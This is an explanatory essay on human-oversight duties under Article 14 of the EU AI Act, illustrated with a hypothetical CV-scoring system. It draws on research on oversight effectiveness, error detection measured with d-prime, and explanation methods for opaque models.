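# Oversight interface design under Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act and model opacity

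## What Article 14 requires providers to build

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), on human oversight, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor them in use, correct their results and stop them. High-risk systems are those that the Act subjects to its strictest design rules because of how they are used. Some are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in Annex III to the Act, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

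Suppose a software company sells a system that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A retail chain buys it to fill warehouse jobs, and a recruiter there works with the scores on a screen. Under the definitions shown beside the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The retail chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the oversight person if the chain has assigned them to monitor the system and intervene. The oversight interface consists of the displays, alerts and controls the recruiter uses to do this.

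The chain can also become a provider. According to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, this happens when a company puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk use. A chain that sets up a chatbot to sift CVs would then have to meet the design duties itself.

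The recruiter's task is hard partly because the model behind the score may be opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it turns a CV into a score even when they can see its parts. The European Commission uses hiring as an example, noting that if nobody can find out why a system reached a result, it is difficult to tell whether an applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. The recruiter may also rely too much on the score, a tendency known as automation bias.

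Adding a recruiter to the process does not take the system out of the high-risk class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The provider must provide for human oversight because the system is high-risk.

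### The duty and its two routes

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 sets the general duty: a high-risk system's design must let natural persons oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". That phrase, which appears only once in the article, makes the interface part of the design duty but prescribes no particular display or control. The test is whether oversight works, but Article 14 does not define effective oversight. Researchers have since proposed four conditions for it.

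AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, has the provider supply the interface and the deployer use it. The agency wants both technical and non-technical staff to be able to oversee the system through this interface. It also notes that such interfaces are common in traditional software but usually at an early stage of development for AI.

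Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For the warehouse jobs, the main risk is discrimination. The provider must consider both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter reusing the warehouse scores to fill office jobs. The Act's definition of intended purpose covers uses described in promotional and sales materials as well as in the instructions for use. A provider that promises in its brochure that one recruiter can clear 500 applications in a morning would therefore have trouble defending an interface that supports careful oversight of only 50 in that time.

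Paragraph 3 makes the measures proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context of use. A tool that only suggests the order in which to read applications needs less than one that sends out rejections on its own. The provider then has two routes, and may take either or both:

- Under point (a), the provider identifies measures and builds them into the system before sale, "when technically feasible". On the hiring system this could be an override button, or a block that holds back a batch of rejections until the recruiter has opened some of the files.
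- Under point (b), the provider identifies measures before sale that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out. The instructions might tell the chain to have a second recruiter read a sample of rejected applications each week without seeing the scores.

The provider identifies the oversight measures on both routes. A hiring company can add its own safeguards, but the provider cannot sell the system without any oversight measures and leave the buyer to devise them.

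Article 14 as a whole makes it hard to argue that a provider can always choose route (b) and deliver a manual instead of an interface, although the words "either one or both" would allow this if read alone. Paragraph 1 still requires a design with appropriate interface tools, and some of the abilities in paragraph 4 depend on software. For example, staff cannot reverse a rejection if the system has no function for doing so, whatever their instructions. Route (b) works better as a supplement, for checks that depend on people and working time. It is harder to determine how far the words "technically feasible" excuse a provider whose model is opaque, and that question is closely tied to the transparency duties in Article 13.

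### Five abilities on the hiring screen

Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable the person overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". AESIA groups points (a) and (c) under understanding the system, and points (b), (d) and (e) under keeping one's autonomy over it.

Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. For understanding, the recruiter should be able to reach fixed information from the score, including which jobs the provider tested the system on, how often it was wrong and which kinds of CV it reads badly. Monitoring requires a view across many applications. If the software that extracts text from CVs fails on one file format, the affected applicants get low scores, but no single record looks odd. A chart comparing this week's scores with last month's would show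 the drop. In AESIA's comparable example of a system that grants social aid, officials should receive plain-language information on how accurate the predictions prove to be and how evenly the system treats similar families, together with details of all its predictions.

Under point (b), the person overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that supply information or recommendations for decisions by people, such as the hiring system. The provider could place a reminder next to the score, or hide the score until the recruiter has noted a first impression. AESIA recommends staff training and a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces errors to test users' judgement and possible overconfidence. Point (b) covers only awareness, and lawyers and psychologists dispute how much awareness achieves.

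Point (c) concerns correct interpretation of the output. A recruiter could mistake a score of 62 for a 62 per cent chance of doing well in the job, or choose between two applicants on a two-point gap that means nothing. The screen should show what the score measures and how precise it is. Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", and AESIA suggests three: going from the general picture to the particular case, fitting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals. A counterfactual states what would have had to be different for the result to change, for example that one more year of warehouse experience would have lifted the applicant above the cut-off. If the model is opaque, the recruiter also needs some reason to believe that the counterfactual is true of the model.

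Point (d) covers several acts that a designer could merge into one button. The recruiter must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, for instance by handling an application from a refugee with foreign certificates entirely by hand. The recruiter must also be able to disregard, override, or reverse a score. Reversal is the hardest of these in hiring, because the rejection letter may already have gone out and someone else may have the job. A provider that takes reversal seriously would build in a delay before letters are sent and a way to reopen a file afterwards.

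Point (e) requires a way to intervene in the system's operation or to interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. The state after stopping clearly matters for an insulin pump, one of AESIA's two running examples, but it also matters in recruitment. If the recruiter presses stop while 300 applications are waiting, a safe state would mean that no more letters go out and all 300 stay in the queue for a person to read. The state would be unsafe if the system stopped scoring but kept rejecting applicants who had no score.

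Under paragraph 5, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 26(2) leaves the staffing to the deployer, and Data Protection Report lists "assigning competent human oversight" among the deployer's duties.

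### Who the oversight person is

Article 14 refers to natural persons "to whom human oversight is assigned" but does not regulate their other duties. In a hiring company, the obvious candidate is the recruiter who already decides on the applicants, but it is less clear whether deciding and overseeing are the same job.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate two positions a person can have in a decision process, which writers often confuse under the label "human in the loop". In the first, which they compare to a gate, the person is a step in the process, and it yields no decision without their contribution. In the second, which they compare to a switch, the process reaches a decision by default, and the person stands outside it and can prevent, modify or override the result.

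The hiring system could work either way. If no applicant hears anything until the recruiter clicks "invite" or "reject", the recruiter is a necessary step. If the system rejects everyone scoring below 60 after two days unless the recruiter intervenes, the recruiter supervises. On an older scale of automation levels, approval and a time-limited veto are adjacent levels. According to Baum and Laux, however, the person's causal role differs in kind between the two. A person whose sign-off is compulsory is still a necessary step, even if signing off has become routine.

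On Baum and Laux's account, oversight belongs to a supervisory position, but holding that position is not enough. The person must also be "systematically prepared" and able to monitor consciously and intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 300 times a day without reading is not overseeing those decisions, even though each one requires the click. Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". They argue that a perfunctory click could satisfy the wording of Article 22 but could not amount to effective oversight.

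Their distinction does not fit the Act perfectly. Point (b) of paragraph 4 is aimed especially at systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, so the drafters expected many oversight persons to decide cases as well. Baum and Laux do not try to interpret the Act's terms, and they accept that one person may hold both roles, but they object to treating the two roles as one. A person who runs a process every day becomes familiar with it and may lose the distance needed to question it, and automation bias adds to this danger.

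They offer two remedies. The first is to add layers of oversight, so that someone independent of the daily decisions reviews overall patterns or compliance. The second is to design the system to show where the decision-maker's judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark. Either would affect what the software company builds for the retail chain. The recruiter needs a screen for individual applicants, but oversight also requires a view of the whole system, preferably one that a colleague who does not choose the applicants can open too.

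Baum and Laux also distinguish types of oversight by timing. People can set limits in advance, such as a rule that the system may never reject anyone by itself. They can supervise the system in real time, or they can review it periodically, which can correct only future decisions. A weekly audit of the warehouse scores may improve the system by next month, but it can't help last week's applicants unless the chain held the letters back until the audit was over. Baum and Laux would count that as real-time supervision with a delay.

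### Where the law stands

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems, which include the hiring system, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

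The law firm Cooley points out that if a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model after that date without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design stays materially unchanged. A provider that launches its scoring system in 2027 could therefore keep selling it without an Article 14 interface until it significantly changes the design.

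Cooley says the Annex III rules were postponed mainly because harmonised standards were late. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement. Following one is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page on AI standards notes. The presumption is still valuable for a duty as open as "effectively overseen", because without it the provider has to show for itself that its design meets the requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, in its October 2026 update, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

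The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Oversight originally shared a document with logging and transparency but now has its own part. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, still described the combined document as the plan in February 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, lists publication on 7 August 2026 and the end of the public enquiry on 7 October 2026. According to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body, the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector.

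DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Going by the names, the weekly re-reading of rejected applications would be retrospective review. A warning that scores have suddenly dropped, with a prompt to pause the batch, would be alert-triggered intervention, and a recruiter watching results as they come in would be continuous monitoring. The draft has a separate part on measures that the deployer implements, so both routes of Article 14(3) have a counterpart. That part includes a heading on limits to residual risk. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own heading, as does the transition to a safe state. Other headings cover reaction time, overload, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and awareness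 of and testing for automation bias. How much a provider must do under each heading will depend on the final text.

Official guidance on Article 14 is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help a provider work out whether a system is high-risk but do not explain how to satisfy the requirements that apply if it is. In the section on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on those requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among those expected from the Commission. For now, a provider designing the recruiter's screen has the text of Article 14, a draft standard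 and non-binding national guidance such as AESIA's, which the agency intends to revise as the standards and the Commission's guidelines appear.

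## What an oversight interface has to provide

Article 14 does not define effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition based on the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk.

Suppose the hiring system marks applicants down for gaps in their employment. A woman who ran a stockroom for ten years and then cared for her father for three scores 41, and the cut-off is 60. According to Sterz and colleagues, the recruiter is effective as an oversight person if and only if they meet four conditions:

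- Causal power: the recruiter can change what the system does or what follows from it, for example by moving the applicant onto the interview list.
- Epistemic access: the recruiter knows enough to see that the score is wrong and which action would put it right. They do not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: the recruiter can decide on that action and carry it out. Someone too exhausted or bored to keep their mind on the screen cannot.
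- Fitting intentions: the recruiter wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. Someone who only wants an empty queue by noon does not.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. If the screen hides what the recruiter needed to know, the retail chain can't fairly blame the recruiter for the rejection. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their concept of responsibility as a legal one. All four conditions come in degrees, so "effective" means effective enough for the context, but Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough.

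### What a screen can supply

Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that usually help or hinder oversight and link each one to the conditions it affects. The table below rearranges their list and marks the factors that hinder oversight with a minus sign.

| Condition | Technical design | The person | The workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | intervention options, adaptability | training, domain expertise | time pressure (−) |
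| Epistemic access | adaptability, understandability, interpretable inputs and outputs, preselection of outputs to review | training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, motivation, exhaustion (−), automation bias (−) | job design, independent thinking, accountability, time pressure (−) |
| Self-control | none | training, conscientiousness, motivation, exhaustion (−), automation bias (−) | job design, accountability |
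| Fitting intentions | none | training, conscientiousness, motivation, exhaustion (−), automation bias (−) | job design, role conflicts (−), accountability (+ or −) |

Technical design, including the interface, contributes only to causal power and epistemic access. Adaptability means the recruiter can, for instance, slow the system down or add information to the display. Preselection means software chooses which outputs a person reviews. In hiring, it could set aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, leaving the recruiter far fewer files to review. But if the preselection tool passes an unfair rejection as fair, the recruiter never sees it.

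The list is based on reasoning and earlier research, and Sterz and colleagues say many of the links still need empirical work. The line between screen and workplace is also less clear than the columns suggest. They mention, under independent thinking, showing the output only after the person has formed a view, and someone has to program that delay. Time pressure can remove the person's causal power if an override is available only for a moment, and in software the provider sets that time limit.

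Having to explain their decisions may make people more attentive, but a recruiter who has to file a report after every override may let a bad score stand. An interface that requires a written reason for overriding a score but not for accepting it would encourage this.

Role conflict is harder to remove through interface design. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. Those in the chain who assign the work have to resolve this conflict when they assign it.

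### Where Article 14(4) falls short

Sterz and colleagues also compare the five abilities in Article 14(4) with their own conditions. They worked from the text that the European Parliament approved in spring 2024, but the substance of the five points did not change in the final Act. The controls in points (d) and (e) support causal power, and the understanding required by points (a) and (c) supports epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, because the law regulates what people do rather than what they want.

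One complaint is that the points vary widely in how abstract they are. Point (e) specifies a stop button, while point (a) requires an understanding of the system's limitations but leaves nearly all the details open. Point (b) singles out automation bias, although hindsight bias, exhaustion and low motivation can also impair oversight. Sterz and colleagues see the paragraph as a loose collection of items and worry that technical standards based on it may not hold up in court.

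They also point out that the paragraph omits the system's inputs. This omission is serious in hiring. Suppose the software that extracts text from CVs skips the right-hand column of a two-column layout, where an applicant has listed six years of warehouse work. The low score may then be reasonable for the text the model received, and an explanation of the score would look reasonable too. The recruiter would find the fault only by comparing the extracted text with the original CV. Point (a), which covers detecting anomalies, can be read to include this comparison, but a provider that works through the paragraph item by item could easily miss it.

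### Controls that change the outcome

A person lacks causal power if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", controls that seem to influence the system but make no relevant difference. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. An option that works is still a real one even if using it is unattractive, as with a button that halts a whole production line.

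Each control that Article 14 requires can turn into a pseudo-option on the hiring system:

- Disregard: the recruiter sets the score aside and judges the application by hand. This achieves little if the system has already sorted the list by score and the recruiter runs out of time before reaching the bottom.
- Override: the recruiter replaces the 41 with their own assessment. The applicant gains nothing if the software that books interviews still reads the original score, or if an overnight update restores it.
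- Reverse: the recruiter undoes a rejection that has already taken effect. If the button changes the applicant's status to "open" but sends no new letter and reserves no interview slot, she remains rejected in practice.
- Stop: the recruiter halts the scoring, but a separate mail program goes on sending the rejections already in its queue.

A provider can find such faults before sale by putting test applications through every control and checking what the applicant would actually receive.

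A working control does not ensure that a person can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the four conditions and names two preconditions for intervention. The person must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. The action must also be feasible, given its effort, cost and urgency. In the paper's hiring case, it could be unclear which of two formally designated oversight persons was responsible. An interface can reduce that risk by showing who is in charge of each batch, but only if the company has decided who that is.

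For high-risk systems, the Spanish supervisor AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect. It is wary of designs in which the system acts and a person may reverse the action later, because the harm may be hard to undo. For both designs, it wants a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan so that the underlying process can recover. For the retail chain, the continuity plan means having people ready to read applications by hand. Without them, few recruiters would dare to press the stop button, because doing so would halt recruitment altogether.

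AESIA also wants the system to log, for every case, the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. The chain could then see how often recruiters depart from the score, and for which applicants.

For monitoring, AESIA expects the provider to supply user manuals that explain how to follow the system's risk management, data, documentation, logs, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity through the interface. A recruiter cannot watch all of these while reading applications. AESIA advises plain language for non-technical staff, but that does not shorten the list, so a recruiter would still need a small selection on the main screen, with the rest a click away.

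### What experts asked for

AESIA's preference for validating every action is hard to reconcile with a workshop study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, in which experts oversaw a grading system. The workshops involved four groups of three people, two groups from computer science and two from psychology, all of whom had graded student work before. Each participant received a sample solution and 82 student answers, 41 for each of two exercises, which OpenAI's o4-mini model had already graded. They had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

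Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient, and many participants felt frustrated, useless or bored. On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, such as answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or tests just below the pass mark. One participant, who wanted to keep students from failing because of an AI error, had a better experience than the rest of the group.

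In a second session the groups designed interfaces on paper. Faas and colleagues drew four user requirements from the discussions and prototypes:

- a clear understanding of the oversight role and its responsibilities
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions
- a meaningful contribution to the process
- exchange with other oversight persons and with the AI

In their prototypes, participants added filters for special cases, confidence scores and highlighting of the passages that decided a grade. Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each test and kept only a button for finishing the task, because deciding on every answer drew them back into grading. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Another designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors.

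Faas and colleagues then combined the results with SMART, a model from work psychology that describes good work as stimulating, allowing mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. This produced twelve considerations for designers:

| Feature of good work | What the designer should consider |
|---|---|
| Stimulating | variety of skills; meaningfulness of oversight |
| Mastery | understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback |
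| Autonomous | choice of timing; choice of method |
| Relational | relationship to peers, to affected people and to the AI |
| Tolerable | avoiding overload; avoiding role conflicts |

The considerations partly fill the gaps in the list by Sterz and colleagues. An interface cannot give a recruiter fitting intentions, but it can make the work less dull and show whom the work helps. Faas and colleagues expect this to make fitting intentions more likely.

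The workshops by Faas and colleagues show what users want, but not whether it helps them catch more errors. The groups drew their interfaces on paper, and nobody tested the drawings against another design. The participants had also worked with the system only briefly. The researchers call for further studies of what the considerations achieve.

Some wishes could do harm. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, and another turned it into a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that such features may increase bias. Another idea was to let users correct a grade only by asking the AI to evaluate the answer again. This keeps the roles of human and AI separate, but on the hiring system it would conflict with the recruiter's power to override. If the model re-evaluates the stockroom manager's CV and returns 41 again, the recruiter has no real way to change the score.

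### Measuring whether people catch errors

An interface can raise the number of errors people catch by helping them recognise errors or by making them suspicious of everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate these two effects. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias, or the criterion, is how much evidence of an error the person needs before reporting one.

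The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they flag. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A person who flags correct and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

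Suppose the hiring system decides on 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. The recruiter flags 60 of the wrong decisions and 90 of the 900 right ones. The hit rate is 0.60 and the false alarm rate is 0.10, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5.

The provider now tries two changes. One is a warning on every page that the system makes mistakes. This doesn't help the recruiter identify which decisions are wrong, so it only lowers the criterion. The other gives the recruiter better information, such as the extracted text beside the original CV.

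| Screen | Wrong decisions flagged (of 100) | Right decisions flagged (of 900) | d′ | Wrong decisions left if the recruiter reverses every flagged one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 90 | about 1.5 | 130 |
| With warning | 80 | about 220 | about 1.5 | about 240 |
| With better information | 80 | 90 | about 2.1 | 110 |

A provider that counted only the errors caught would rate the two changes as equal. But the warning also causes about 130 extra false alarms. If the recruiter acts on them, they will change outputs that were right, which is called overcorrection.

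The last column shows that in all three cases the recruiter leaves more wrong decisions than the 100 the system made alone, because right decisions are nine times as common as wrong ones. Counting all errors equally is too crude for hiring, where an unnecessary interview does less harm than an unjust rejection. Still, the figures suggest that the recruiter should look more closely at a flagged decision before reversing it.

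The layout of a screen can move the criterion by itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. They calculated the criterion as c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where a lower value means that the person needs less evidence to say yes. Participants who saw an AI recommendation had a lower criterion than those without AI help, while the type of screen had no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy. A version that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation left the criterion roughly unchanged, but they took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation. Participants were looking for a word theme, not AI errors, so a provider cannot tell from this result which screen would help recruiters catch wrong scores.

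To raise sensitivity, the interface has to improve the evidence. Gaube and colleagues divide this task into making the relevant information available, getting people to notice it, and ensuring they interpret it correctly. For the two-column CV, the screen has to show the extracted text, highlight the missing passage, and explain that a missing work history lowers the score. If the screen only shows the extracted text, the recruiter may overlook it.

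Measuring d′ requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and nobody knows this in live recruitment. The forced error mode that AESIA recommends avoids this problem by using deliberate errors, which the person has to mark and correct. Because the tester knows where the errors are, they can count hits and false alarms. AESIA suggests the mode for training and for testing before launch, but restricts it to test environments because planted errors in live use could cause real ones. The result will overstate how well the interface helps people detect errors if the planted errors are cruder than real ones, or if recruiters pay more attention because they know it is a test.

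Langer and colleagues stress that someone must first decide what counts as unfair. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a provider of a system for choosing interview candidates that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its test of fairness, and ask whether that choice binds the deployer's oversight person. If the retail chain instead compares individual applicants, the same flag could be a hit by its standard and a false alarm by the provider's. The two companies need to agree on a standard before they can calculate a meaningful d′ for unfair scores.

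### Whether people can do the job

Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight and argues that the evidence does not show people can perform the oversight these policies require. According to Sterz and colleagues' account of his criticism, nobody has shown that people and AI systems can reliably be combined to make better decisions than either would alone. People miss errors because they trust the system too much, or override correct outputs because they trust it too little. Training and confidence scores help only inconsistently. Oversight may then serve mainly to legitimise flawed systems. Green therefore wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to, and a larger role for institutions.

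The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) shares part of this worry, warning that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, often because of poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) also supports Green. In its experiment with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, only 12.5 per cent reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

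Sterz and colleagues reply that the record is mixed. Human operators have caught automation errors in some studies, and researchers now better understand what helps them do so. They also cite a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The machine decides if the set holds only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. They consider it a mistake to dismiss oversight before anyone has made clear what effective oversight is.

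This reply shows that people can sometimes oversee a system effectively, but not that a particular recruiter using a particular screen will. The answer-set example is also closer to shared decision-making than to oversight, because the person never sees the cases in which the machine is confidently wrong. Green's demand for evidence therefore still stands. The four conditions help to meet it by showing where to look when oversight fails. If recruiters miss planted errors, the provider can check whether the screen hid the relevant information, the recruiters had too little time, or the override did not work. A new interface can fix only some of these faults.

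## What an interface can show of an opaque model

A recruiter who misses a wrong score may have lacked the relevant information, and with an opaque model the provider may lack it too. Whether the Act allows such a model depends largely on Article 13, which covers transparency towards deployers. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and the oversight measures. "Where applicable", they must also describe how the system can help explain its output and include the information deployers need to interpret it. These duties start on the same dates as those of Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page.

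### Does the Act rule out opaque models?

*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti et al., 2023) argues that the Act neither bans opaque models nor requires explainable AI, which covers techniques for showing why a model produced an output. On this reading, the Act relies on documentation, other forms of transparency and human oversight.

Others find a stronger duty in Article 14(4)(c), which mentions "interpretation tools and methods". *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) treats this phrase as an explicit reference to explainable AI. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) notes more cautiously that the documentation duties concern the system as a whole, but that overseeing individual results may indirectly require explanations of individual outputs. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) hold in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against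 EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* that the Act implicitly requires explainable AI.

The three works from 2023 analysed the draft, and legislators later softened two phrases in it. Under the draft, the person overseeing the system had to take the interpretation tools into account "in particular", whereas the final text mentions them "for example". The draft also required that person to "fully understand" the system's capacities, which the European Commission's current text changes to "properly understand". Both changes favour Panigutti and colleagues. *Recital 72*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts against them, though recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding. It gives opacity as a reason for the transparency duty and says deployers should understand how the system works.

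*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) observed that the draft Article 13 left open what interpretability requires technically, as does the final text. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, suggests that general information about a system's abilities and limits would usually be enough, unless only an interpretable model or an explanation technique can control a particular risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the project behind his paper, and his position suits companies that sell opaque models. It also fits the words "where applicable" better than a general duty to explain does.

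For the hiring system, this would mean that the provider may use an opaque model if the recruiter knows what a score of 62 means and how often such scores are wrong. The provider would need to give more information if the retail chain had no other way to discover that the model lowers people's scores for career breaks. As Sovrano and colleagues note, Article 86 also requires deployers of Annex III systems to give affected people a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The chain, as the deployer, would struggle to write this explanation if it knew only the score.

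### Opacity and technical feasibility

Under Article 14(3)(a), the provider builds oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible". A provider might argue that nobody can build a faithful explanation of its model, so the duty moves to Article 14(3)(b) and the retail chain must deal with the problem.

The wording supports this argument only for individual measures. Opacity may prevent the provider from displaying the model's true reasons, but it does not prevent an override, a stop button, a view of the extracted CV text or a chart of scores by group. Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and it does not include the words "when technically feasible".

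Route (b) also covers only measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". The chain knows less about the model than the provider does, so an instruction to "check the model's reasoning" would be useless, but one to have a colleague re-read some rejected applications without seeing the scores could work. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider controls the system's design, its interface and the content of the instructions. The deployer controls the workload and working environment, so it is less able than the provider to solve a display problem passed on to it.

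The Act does not settle whether feasibility depends on the model the provider chose or on the task. If a simpler model would score warehouse applicants about as well as an opaque one, a faithful explanation is feasible for the task, and a provider that chooses the opaque model has made it infeasible. Judging feasibility only by the chosen model would therefore reward providers for choosing opaque ones. The safest course for a provider is to record which models it compared and what it would have lost by using the simpler one.

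### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026). The recruiter might see a red bar beside a career break and a green one beside a forklift licence. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The interface shows the weights in the sum as bars. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It adds the features in every possible order and averages the change in score each feature causes.

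The stockroom manager with the career break scored 41. Suppose the average score is 55, and the model gives 43 with only her career break filled in, 61 with only her experience filled in, and 41 with both.

| Order of adding the features | Change from career break | Change from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Career break first | −12 | −2 |
| Experience first | −20 | +6 |
| SHAP value (average) | −16 | +2 |

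The two SHAP values add up to −14, the change from 55 to 41. But the recruiter sees a small green bar for experience. A single number per feature cannot show that the candidate's experience lowered the score once the model had taken the career break into account.

Sovrano and colleagues rated ten such methods from 1 to 5, revising ChatGPT's initial estimates against the research literature. Exact SHAP received 5 and LIME 2 for including only features that influence the output. LIME also received 1 for stability. Schnurr reports that it can produce different or even contradictory explanations for the same input, so a recruiter who opened the same file twice might see two different charts. He also warns that developers can manipulate such explanations. SHAP is more stable but takes more computing, and the approximations that make it faster can reduce its accuracy.

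Counterfactuals avoid part of this problem. A method such as DiCE searches for small changes to the input that flip the model's decision. When the search succeeds, the statement "with one more year of warehouse experience she would have passed" is true of the model, because the software has run the altered application through it. The statement can still mislead, because many different changes may flip the same decision. Another run of the search may find a different one, which is why DiCE received only 1 for stability. The software also needs assumptions about which features can change independently, or it may suggest something impossible, such as gaining five years' experience without getting older.

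### Confidence scores and sets of answers

A classification model usually produces a number for each possible answer, and software converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The recruiter sees "reject, 80 per cent confident". The figure is calibrated if the model is right in 80 per cent of the cases where it shows 80 per cent. Providers can check this on past cases and adjust the figures. A language model can also generate a confidence figure as part of its text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that such figures are often too high, particularly on specialised questions.

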